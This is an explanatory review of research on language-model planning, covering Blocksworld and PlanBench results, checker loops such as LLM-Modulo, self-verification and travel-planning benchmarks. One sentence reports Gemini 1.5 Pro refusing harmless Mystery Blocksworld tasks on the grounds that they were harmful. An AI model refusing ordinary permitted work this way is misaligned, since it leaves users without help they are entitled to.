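The same pattern appeared outside planning. When GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words, worked examples raised its score from 10% to 51%, but the gain disappeared as the lists got longer. Examples with incorrect reasoning raised the score almost as much, to 48%, which suggests that the model was copying the form of the examples more than their logic. The exception was tracking whether a coin is heads or tails after a series of flips, where accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 30 steps.

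Language models may have failed early tests because small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps only 36% of the time, even if its method is correct. Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can come up, and the models got all of them right when given them one at a time, yet they still failed on long expressions. This rules out errors in the calculations themselves, but not errors in copying the expression or finding the part to work on next, which also become more likely as expressions get longer.

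Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, gave a less clear result. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld tasks with their solutions, and its score rose from 1% to 20%. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes this effect as limited, although it is a twentyfold improvement from little data. More data later removed most of the remaining errors. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, produced valid plans for 99.2% of new tasks of the kind they had trained on.

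But such training may not carry over to new names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned planner scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld. The planner tended to answer with the original actions instead of following the new rules, even when the prompt gave the first renamed step.

### Was it retrieval?

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) attributes these results to approximate retrieval. On this account, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, and can mix several sources. The resulting plan may be new, but the model has not searched for it or checked that its steps fit together.

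This account fits much of the evidence. It correctly implied that renaming would lower performance, since little text describes attacking objects to restore harmony. GPT-4 also solved more tasks in English than in PDDL (206 against 75, with one example in the prompt), although PDDL is more precise. InstructGPT-3 failed many tasks it had previously solved when the researchers changed the example in the prompt. GPT-4 was not clearly better at tasks with short solutions than at tasks with long ones, but a planner that searches, or one that makes occasional slips, should find the short ones easier.

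The account is harder to test on fine-tuned models. Kambhampati accepted that more training data might well improve their guesses, but said that this would only turn planning into retrieval. A high score on familiar tasks therefore can't be evidence against the account, which leaves the renamed tasks as almost the only test. But a model might fail those for at least two other reasons.

The replacement words may themselves lower accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, refused to answer Mystery tasks on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the same tasks under 15 different sets of names. The model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% and was lowest when the new names suggested a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. The loss from renaming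 also varies between models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, still solved 40.0% of 40 tasks with all the names replaced, down from 67.5% with the original names. Misleading words can't fully explain GPT-4's results, though, because it did even worse when the names were random strings, which have no meaning.

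The models may also have had too little space to write out their reasoning. The standard PlanBench prompt ends where the plan begins, so a model has to choose its first action before writing anything down. This makes planning much harder when every rule uses unfamiliar names. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to solve a Mystery task. The version of GPT-4 in the PlanBench tests could handle only about 8,000 tokens, including the prompt, so a solution that long would not have fit.

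However, extra writing helped GPT-4 only a little. When a prompt asked it to write out the state before and after each action, it solved 35.6% of ordinary tasks and 9% of Mystery tasks, compared with 34.3% and 4.3% without the extra writing. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model without reasoning training, also wrote out its reasoning in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, and it solved 92% of ordinary tasks and 18% of Mystery tasks. The difference between the two models suggests that a model must learn to use the extra writing.

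Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined QwQ-32B's internal encodings as it worked. Whatever name a task gave to picking up a block, such as "attack", the model's encoding of that name gradually moved towards a common encoding for the action. Inserting the later encodings early in its working raised accuracy, so they were contributing to the solution. The model QwQ-32B was built from, which had no reasoning training, showed almost the same shift when it read QwQ-32B's long working. It did not produce long working of its own, and its output broke down when the researchers tried to make it continue QwQ-32B's working.

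So the retrieval account described reasonably well how the early models answered, but it was a poor guide to what they could do after further training. Mystery Blocksworld requires, among other things, working out what a word means from the rules alone, and a model that scored zero on the test was already capable of that.

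## How much of a good plan comes from an outside checker?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper that language models can't plan on their own but can help with planning. In their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests plans and sound checkers outside the model test them. The errors go back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends either with a plan that has passed every test or with no plan. This matters for the ceiling argument because a model that fails most planning tasks alone could still be part of a system that solves them.

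### One round of the loop

Suppose the model gets the earlier task of building A on B on C from three loose blocks. With VAL as the checker, a round could go like this:

1. The model receives the task in English, as on PlanBench, and writes a plan: pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C.
2. A translator puts the plan into the format that VAL reads.
3. VAL reports that the third action has an unmet condition, which is that B must be clear.
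4. A controller program adds this message to the prompt, after the failed plan, and asks for another plan.

If the model now answers with "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B", VAL accepts the plan and the loop stops. The group's experiments allowed up to 15 rounds before counting the task as failed.

A more realistic task could have several checkers, such as one for timing and one for resources. The controller then combines the errors they find into one message. It can also ask for a different kind of plan, so that the model doesn't keep proposing variations on the same idea. The plan has to pass every check of a hard requirement. Language models may judge softer matters such as style, where nobody expects a guarantee.

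The model's main role is to guess plans, but the paper gives it several others. The model also translates plans into the formats the checkers need and helps users fill in the gaps in a vague request. It helps experts draft the checkers' rules, including the available actions and their conditions and effects, and can suggest which checkers a task needs.

People approve the rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they take no part in the loop of proposing and checking plans. They stay out partly to save time, and partly because a person who keeps prompting a model until its plan is right may be doing the planning. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

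The system's guarantee holds only if the checkers' rules are correct. If a model drafted the rules for Blocksworld and left out the condition that a block must be clear, VAL would accept the invalid plan above. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such mistakes in a formal description can make a plan fail when somebody carries it out.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that classical planners can be orders of magnitude more efficient than this loop on problems those planners can solve. They argue for using the loop on tasks that don't fit a planner's formal language. They compare it to NASA mission planning, where several people and programs each check a plan from their own perspective and can only report no objection.

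### What VAL added to GPT-4

The main evidence for the loop on classical tasks comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, which paired GPT-4 with VAL on 50 tasks of each kind:

| Tasks | Solved within 15 rounds of feedback | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

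The researchers tested the loop only on tasks that GPT-4 had already failed on its first attempt, so the position paper understates the loop's benefit by presenting these as GPT-4's scores with a checker. If those tasks were typical of its failures, the loop would solve 82% of the 66% of Blocksworld tasks that GPT-4 first failed, raising its overall score from 34% to about 88%. The same calculation gives about 74% for Logistics and 14% for Mystery Blocksworld.

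A follow-up study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), supports the Blocksworld estimate. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 newly generated tasks alone and 88 with VAL, an outside plan checker.

The loop helped much less with Mystery Blocksworld because VAL only checks plans, and GPT-4 rarely proposed anything close to a valid one.

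### Are the failures independent?

If GPT-4 had a 34.6% chance of solving each task on every try, and the tries were independent, it would solve 99.8% of tasks within 15 tries (1 − 0.654¹⁵). The actual figure was 82%, which suggests that failures cluster on the same tasks.

But the two figures come from different settings. The 34.6% covers all 600 tasks, with no solved example in the prompt, while the 82% covers only tasks that GPT-4 had already failed, and those prompts included an example. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness of its answers. GPT-4 would have repeated itself if VAL's feedback had not changed the prompt, so the later attempts were revisions, not independent tries.

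Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran a more suitable experiment. They increased the randomness of GPT-4's answers and gave it the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, until a sound checker accepted an answer. They used 100 tasks of each of four kinds: the two versions of Blocksworld, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match).

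The columns headed "if independent" in this table show what the one-try scores would imply:

| Tasks | One try | 15 tries, if independent | 15 tries, actual | 25 tries, if independent | 25 tries, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99.9% | 68% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

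The failures do cluster on certain tasks, since going from 15 tries to 25 solved only four more Blocksworld tasks. The extra randomness may have lowered GPT-4's success rate per try, but that can't explain the pattern. A rate of 7.3% on every task would give 68% after 15 tries and 85% after 25. The results look more like GPT-4 almost never solves about 30 of the 100 tasks and solves the others more than half the time.

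Difficulty is also uneven in other fields. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found many problems that the model could solve but rarely did. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues that attributes the slow gains from repeated sampling to success rates that vary widely between problems. For the ceiling argument, this makes an average score a poor guide to what repeated attempts can achieve. A score of 40% could come from a model that solves every task 40% of the time, which a checker could bring close to 100%, or from one that always solves the same 40 tasks out of 100 and never the others, which a checker can't help.

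### How much does the feedback help?

Resampling gives the model no information about its mistakes, so comparing it with the full loop shows what the feedback adds. Stechly and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback from a sound checker, with up to 15 rounds each:

| Tasks | Only "wrong" | First error | All errors | No feedback, 15 tries | No feedback, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
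| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

They conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. On three of the four kinds of task, 25 tries without feedback worked better than every kind of feedback. Those tries also take less compute than one might expect, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

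Blocksworld is the exception. Feedback on the first error raised GPT-4's score by 47 points, while 25 tries without feedback raised it by 32. Naming the error raised the score 27 points more than just rejecting the plan, which doesn't fit the paper's remark that the three kinds of feedback made very little difference. The earlier study by Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 74% for a verdict alone and 86% when VAL named the first error. That study used only 50 tasks for each of these conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

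### Where does the optimization come from?

In this system, the model proposes candidate plans and the checker selects among them. One of the group's four-block tasks shows how much each can contribute. At the start, the orange block is on the yellow one, which is on the red one, and the blue block stands alone. The goal is a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red and red on orange.

The shortest plan takes ten actions, two for each of five moves: put orange on the table, put yellow on the table, stack red on orange, stack blue on red, and stack yellow on blue. No other ten-action plan works. Multiplying the number of legal actions at each step gives 41,472, so ten random legal actions would reach the goal once in that many tries on average. The plan therefore carries 15.3 bits of optimization relative to random actions.

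VAL would be little help to someone guessing ten-action plans at random, since only about one in 2,800 sets of 15 guesses would include a valid plan. Choosing among 15 candidates adds at most 3.9 bits, so if a model can reliably solve this task in 15 unaided tries, at least 11.4 bits come from its candidates. Error messages can add more than selection because they show the model where to look. But VAL only reports illegal actions and unmet goals, so the model still has to find a better plan.

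*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* also tested GPT-4's plans as drafts for LPG, a classical planner that can start from a draft plan and repair its faults. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 when it started from nothing and 20.1 when it started from a random draft. On Logistics, the figures were 51, 78 and 144. About half of each GPT-4 draft survived into the final plan, so the drafts contained useful pieces even though most of the drafts were invalid. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's drafts were no better than starting from nothing.

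LPG would have solved these tasks anyway, so GPT-4's drafts saved effort without making success more likely. By the definition of optimization used here, the drafts carried no bits for an executor who had LPG. They also made the Blocksworld plans longer, with an average of 10.8 actions instead of 8.5.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's plans helped people. Forty-nine participants worked on Blocksworld tasks alone, and 48 saw a plan from GPT-4 first. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people in the second group mistook a wrong plan for a correct one, and two of them submitted it. A direct comparison like this could measure a plan's optimization, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and most people can solve these tasks without help.

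### GPT-4 as its own checker

If models could check their own plans, they wouldn't need an outside checker like VAL. Many researchers expected self-checking to work because checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group doubted that this difference in difficulty would help a system that retrieves plausible text instead of computing an answer.

Stechly and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 check its own answers. Its Blocksworld score rose from 40% to 55%, well below the 87% it reached with VAL. Its score fell on the other tasks, from 16% to 2% on graph colouring, from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24 and from 4% to 0% on Mystery Blocksworld.

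Those scores fell because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and then replaced them with wrong ones. When tested separately as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones. Its accuracy there was 72%, only slightly better than the 69% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

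Accepting 19% of invalid plans is a much bigger problem in a loop, because each invalid plan gives the checker another chance to make a mistake, and the first mistake ends the loop. If its errors were independent, the checker would accept at least one of 15 invalid plans 95% of the time. In the study by Valmeekam and colleagues, 45 of GPT-4's 100 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of them.

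GPT-4's attempt at the four-block task above shows both kinds of mistake. Its first plan tried to pick up the red block while the blue one was on top of it. As checker, GPT-4 rejected this plan, but its stated reason, that the blue block was on top of the yellow one, was false. Its third plan built a tower with yellow on orange, orange on blue and blue on red. Every action was legal, but the plan met only one of the goal's three parts, and GPT-4 declared it valid.

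GPT-4 often rejected plans for the wrong reasons. It rejected 70 of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an illegal action, but correctly described the fault in only 8. When asked to reason step by step before judging a plan, GPT-4 accepted 26 invalid plans instead of 64, but it also rejected more valid ones. The score of the whole loop barely changed, at 53%.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind had much more success with self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model without reasoning training, and gave it the tasks in PDDL, with 16 solved examples in the prompt.

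After writing a plan, the model received a second prompt with instructions for checking it. For each action, the model had to look up the conditions in the rules, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. It then had to label the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal. If it found a fault, the plan and the critique went into the next prompt, for up to ten rounds of revision. In some tests, the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. VAL scored the final plans but gave the model no feedback, except in a comparison that used VAL as the checker.

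| Tasks | No checking | Self-checking | VAL as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks (with voting) | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (with voting) | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid, a maze with keys | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
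| Mini-Grid, harder tasks | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On most of these tasks, self-checking produced more than half of the improvement that VAL did. It also raised other models' scores on the smaller Blocksworld tasks, from 68.0% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 42.8% to 64.2% for GPT-4o. It did not help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, on Blocksworld.

Self-checking helped mainly when the instructions had the model do what VAL does, which is to follow the plan and keep track of the state. In tests with three to seven blocks, self-checking raised the model's score from about 56% to 79.5%. When the instructions left out the three-step procedure, the score reached only 64.0%, and when the prompt just asked the model to reason about whether the plan was correct, it reached only 57.5%.

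Step-by-step checking requires a model that can track the state reliably. On PlanBench, GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a sequence of actions only about a third of the time, which may be why the checking helped it so little. The gain also varied with the format of the problem. When Bohnet and colleagues used the Arizona group's prompts with a single example, step-by-step checking raised Gemini's score from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English.

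These results refute the general claim that language models can't check plans, although the claim was a fair description of GPT-4. They also count against the argument that checking should be no easier than planning for a language model. But Gemini had some outside help in the best Blocksworld results, because its checking prompt included eight worked examples that the researchers had compared with a PDDL validator's verdicts. The examples probably made little difference, since Gemini did about as well without them on problems with three to seven blocks.

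A sound checker such as VAL still lets the user know when the loop has failed to find a valid plan, an advantage the scores don't show. When self-checking fails, the model has usually labeled an invalid plan correct. On the smaller Blocksworld tasks, the loop with VAL solves 91.5% and self-checking solves 89.3%, but a user of the self-checking system can't tell which of its plans belong to the remaining 10.7%. This hardly matters for stacking blocks, but it matters a lot if carrying out a bad plan is expensive or can't be undone.

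### When is a sound checker available?

Bohnet and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. But their own method relies on explicit conditions and effects, so they mostly demonstrate it in worlds where a sound checker is easy to write. Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24 are closed formal worlds, in which a short program can apply every rule. Mathematical proofs in a formal language are another case, because a proof checker can test every step.

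Checking software is less reliable, because tests cover only some of the situations the code may face. *Large Language Monkeys* points out that tests, unlike the more thorough proof checkers, can accept faulty code and reject correct code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that accepting faulty code caps what resampling can achieve, however much computing is used. They also found that weaker models wrote more faulty code that passed the tests, and that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

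Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and 5% of invalid ones. If 40% of a model's candidate plans are valid, 93% of the plans that pass are valid. If only 1% are valid, that share falls to 17%, and generating more candidates doesn't change it. An imperfect checker is therefore least reliable on the tasks where a model most needs help. To pick out a valid plan that turns up once in a million candidates, a checker would have to accept far fewer than one in a million invalid ones.

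Some researchers are trying to make checkers more widely available. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati co-wrote, describes the scarcity of checkers outside maths and code as a central problem. Its system has a language model turn a written policy, such as a telecom company's customer service rules, into programs that check a model's reasoning while it works. If the model can't fix a violation, the system gives no answer. In one version, the model that writes the programs also writes a formal statement of the policy and machine-checked proofs that the programs match it, so people only have to review the formal statement.

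With these checks, a small model's success rate on a set of telecom tasks rose from 32% to 87%. The guarantee depends on a correct formal statement and on extracting the right facts from the model's reasoning. A language model often does this extraction. The paper acknowledges that vague rules, such as one to prioritise customer satisfaction, are harder to turn into programs.

Another approach is to accept a checker that isn't sound. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a language model grade attempts at tasks in coding, robotics and medicine. It averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which allows finer distinctions than the single grade the model would write down. With this method, the system solved 78.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. Such a checker can be useful wherever a model can tell good work from bad,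 but it can't guarantee that a plan is correct.

Most open-ended plans have at best partial checkers, because nobody can list every condition and effect that matters for developing a vaccine or breaking into a bank. Partial checkers can catch some mistakes, such as a budget that doesn't add up or a chemical step that violates known rules, and experts can object to others. A plan that passes these checks may still fail for a reason none of them covers, and the planner may learn of it only when someone carries out the plan.

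## What do travel-planning tests add to block-stacking tests?

Planning a trip falls between stacking blocks and developing a vaccine, because a program can check the prices, dates and opening hours, but nobody can list everything that makes a trip good. Travel tests therefore show how language models handle many requirements at once, including some the traveler never mentions.

Travel plans are simpler than block-stacking plans in one way, because their steps rarely undo one another. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* that travel tasks are scheduling problems, which are generally less complex than classical planning. The hard part is choosing flights, hotels and restaurants that together satisfy every requirement.

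### How TravelPlanner works

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,225 requests for trips within the United States. A typical easy request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, with a budget of $1,400. Three-day trips cover one city, five-day trips two and seven-day trips three. Medium requests are for groups and add a requirement about food or rooms, such as a room that allows pets. Hard requests add three requirements, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

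The model uses six search tools to look up its options in a database of almost four million records, most of them flights. In an easier version of the test, the researchers choose the cities and put all the necessary data in the prompt.

A plan has to meet the traveler's own requirements, called hard constraints, and follow eight "commonsense" rules that the request doesn't state. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint and rule. In early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, had a final pass rate of 0.6% when it used the search tools and 4.4% when the prompt contained the data. None of the other models passed any task with the tools.

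Later papers often contrast these scores with a human score of 100%, which follows from how the test was built. Twenty graduate students wrote plans for the requests, and a plan counted only if it passed the checking program. The researchers then reset each request's budget to match the cost of its plan. This guarantees that every task has a solution, but it doesn't show how often a person would find one on the first attempt.

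### Why the final pass rate is so low

The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's results on the easy requests, with the data in the prompt:

| Requirement | Plans that met it |
|---|---|
| Use only flights, hotels and other items from the database | 76.4% |
| Leave out nothing essential, such as a place to sleep | 94.5% |
| Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 89.1% |
| Move between cities in a reasonable way | 99.4% |
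| Never repeat a restaurant | 91.1% |
| Never repeat an attraction | 100% |
| Avoid conflicting transport, such as flying one way and driving your own car the other | 60.1% |
| Stay the minimum number of nights that each place requires | 37.4% |
| Stay within the budget | 37.4% |
| **All nine at once** | **8.0%** |

The plans met each of the nine requirements 76% of the time on average, but only one plan in twelve passed. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). To pass 90% of tasks, it would have to meet each requirement 98.8% of the time.

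Multiplying GPT-4-Turbo's actual pass rates gives 4.9%. The real share of plans without a fault is a little higher because some plans failed on several points at once, so fewer plans had any fault.

The two weakest results are on budgets and minimum stays, constraints that depend on the whole trip. A model that picks one item at a time can choose a reasonable hotel for Tuesday that leaves too little money for the rest of the trip. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need ways to look ahead and to revise earlier choices.

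A joint score also treats all failures alike. A plan that repeats a restaurant fails, and so does a plan with no hotel. A traveler can easily replace the repeated restaurant on the spot, so the final pass rate understates how useful the plans are to someone who doesn't follow them literally.

### Adding structure around the model

Several groups soon raised the score by building programs around models that did badly alone. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues used the LLM-Modulo loop of proposing, checking and revising, with TravelPlanner's code doing the checking. Ten rounds raised GPT-4o's score from 8.3% to 23.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25.0%. An earlier study from the same group, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), found that plans most often failed the checks on cost, on accommodation and on whether their information matched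 the database.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, handed the search to Z3, a general-purpose solver. A language model first turns the request into a list of steps, such as "the first journey is on day 1 and the last on day 3", then turns each step into code that states the requirement formally. Z3 looks for a combination of choices that satisfies every requirement. If none exists, it identifies the conflicting requirements, and the model suggests a change, such as a different destination.

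With Claude 3 Opus as the translator, this method passed 93.3% of the 180 requests in the validation set, which is used for developing and comparing methods, and 93.9% of the 1,000 in the test set. The model did no searching, and it didn't have to work out the unstated rules because the researchers had written three worked examples whose code covered almost every kind of requirement in the test.

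*TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that divides the work between rules and a language model. The system first retrieves the relevant flights, hotels and restaurants. It then fixes the order of the cities and the days in each before filling in the details, and no later choice may break a requirement that the plan already meets. Finally, it goes through up to eight rounds of small repairs. With GPT-4o, it passed 91.1% of the validation tasks, taking an average of 23 seconds on each.

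The joint-score problem persists in TriFlow's results, even though its plans meet each requirement at a very high rate. On the 60 hard requests, its plans met each requirement at least 95% of the time, but only 80% of the plans met all of them. The total number of violations roughly equals the number of failed plans, so most failed plans had just one fault.

Adding structure doesn't always help this much. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that its system of several cooperating agents scored 36.8% on requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for a standard tool-using model.

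The highest score without a formal solver came from Mind Evolution, a search method that *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap Google model. This table compares the methods on the validation set. Its third column gives scores for single attempts with the data in the prompt.

| Added structure | Model | Model alone | With the structure |
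|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo loop | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| LLM-Modulo loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| LLM-Modulo loop | o1-preview | 10.0% | 65% |
| Translation for a solver | GPT-4 | 4.4% | 93.3% |
| TriFlow | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 91.1% |
| Mind Evolution | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.6% | 95.6% |

The o1-preview figures come from Hao and colleagues. Without the loop, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored only slightly higher than the other models, but it gained far more from the loop than they did.

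### How Mind Evolution works

Mind Evolution treats plans like a population of animals under selective breeding. For each travel request, it goes through these steps:

1. Gemini writes five separate plans.
2. An evaluator program scores each plan and lists its faults. Gemini then plays two characters, a critic who analyses the faults and an author who writes a better plan. This continues until there are four versions of each plan.
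3. To produce the next generation, the program picks up to five earlier plans at random, favoring those with high scores. Gemini combines and improves them through the same exchange between critic and author. Now and then it starts a new plan from nothing.
4. Four populations, called islands, develop mostly apart, which keeps the search from settling on one idea too early. Each island passes copies of its five best plans to the next. Every three generations, the program clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and restarts them with good plans that differ from each other.
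5. The search stops when a plan passes every check, or after ten generations. By then it has produced up to 800 plans.

An average task took 174 model calls and cost 29 cents, compared with a tenth of a cent for a single attempt. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, took over the tasks Flash had failed, the combined system passed all 180.

Lee and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts. When the model wrote up to 800 independent plans per task, at least one passed on only 55.6% of tasks. If every task had the same 5.6% chance on each try, about 80 tries would have solved 99% of them. The failures therefore clustered on certain tasks, as they did in block stacking. Ten separate chains of up to 80 revisions solved 82.8% of tasks.

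The researchers think independent attempts did poorly because the model never learned the rules that the request doesn't state, such as not visiting a restaurant twice. Without feedback, a model can repeat the same mistake 800 times, but if it reads the evaluator's comments, it finds out about the rule after breaking it.

These comments contain a lot of information. The evaluator is a modified version of TravelPlanner's own checking program, which scores a plan by its number of violations and describes each one. One plan for a trip from South Bend to Atlanta had no accommodation for the second night, and its room for the first night required a stay of at least two nights. The evaluator reported both problems and suggested staying longer or choosing another room, even a more expensive one.

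Adding these written comments raised the success rate from 76.1% to 91.1% in a version of the system that already used the scores. The prompts also contained advice based on mistakes in the validation set, such as checking whether a different order of cities would be cheaper. This advice was probably not tailored too closely to those tasks, because the system did almost as well on the test set (95.2%) as on the validation set.

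A passing plan was about 17 times as likely with Mind Evolution as with a single attempt, a gain of 4.1 bits. Gemini's proposals, the search and the rules coded into the evaluator all contributed. Lee and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a program to evaluate the plans. A real traveler has no such program, but TravelPlanner already had one, which also decided the final score.

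### Newer travel tests

Researchers still use TravelPlanner. In November 2026, *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* reported that refining GPT-4o's plans raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35% in one experiment and from 20% to 45% in another. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and harder tests give a better idea of what newer models can do.

In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' *DeepPlanning* (2026), the model has to schedule each day to the minute and find out for itself facts such as a museum's closing day. The best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, got 35.0% of the travel plans entirely right. With reasoning turned off, it got 0.4%. Its partial scores at high effort were much higher. It passed an average of 88.5% of eight groups of commonsense checks and met all of the traveler's personal requirements in 83.3% of plans. If failures were independent and equally common in each group,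 these rates would give a joint score of 31%, close to the actual 35.0%.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in July 2026 on 800 requests, of which 533 have a solution. The other 267 are impossible, for example because no flight connects two of the cities, and the model should refuse them and give the right reason. The database is artificial and its 212,530 records are consistent with each other, so a program can check every plan without a language model.

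A fully feasible plan has to include every requested item and city, stay within the budget and meet the traveler's unstated needs. It must also use only real records from the database, keep to opening hours and leave enough time for each journey. The table shows the best model, the runner-up and one weaker model:

| | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully feasible plan, solvable tasks | 46.2% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
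| All the traveler's needs met | 50.7% | 32.8% | 30.2% |
| Nothing invented | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Physically executable | 86.3% | 44.8% | 14.1% |
| Impossible request refused for the right reason | 97.0% | 93.6% | 91.0% |

The median model produced a fully feasible plan for only 6.6% of the solvable tasks. Invented hotels and flights, a common fault in 2024, had become rare among the better models. The models differed much more in how often their plans fitted opening hours and travel times. DeepSeek-V3.2 seldom invented anything, but few of its plans met these timing constraints, even though the models had a free tool that calculated travel times exactly as the scoring program did.

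These scores aren't an upper limit for mid-2026 systems. Each model got one simple setup with at most 15 paid tool calls per task, and the test included none of Anthropic's Claude models. TravelPlanner's history suggests that a better setup could raise the scores a lot.

### Requirements that nobody states

GPT-5.6 lost most of its points on TREK to unstated needs. A user may mention that the traveler has children or a disability without saying what the plan must include as a result. GPT-5.6 met such needs on 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time.

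To score these needs with a program, the researchers wrote them down in a fixed table that links each of 13 types of traveler to certain facilities. A plan passes if its hotels and other bookings have those facilities. Qi and colleagues argue that every lost point reflects a limitation of the model or its setup, because each task comes with a reference answer that gets a perfect score. But the reference answers only show that a perfect score is possible for someone who knows the table. A sensible planner who has never seen it could choose a suitable hotel for different reasons and fail. A plan that the traveler would hate can also pass, because the table mostly lists facilities.

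TravelPlanner has the same difficulty. Its common-sense rules forbid repeating a restaurant, but many travelers happily return to one they liked. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the rules reflect the team's own consensus. The test can also miss things that matter. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that TravelPlanner takes travel times from a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route.

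In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to capture what the rules leave out by having language models play the traveler, go through the plan one activity at a time, and rate things like tiredness and time pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on explicit requirements but 0.64 on preferences that followed from the traveler's profile. Of its valid plans, 99% had problems with pace, such as too little rest.

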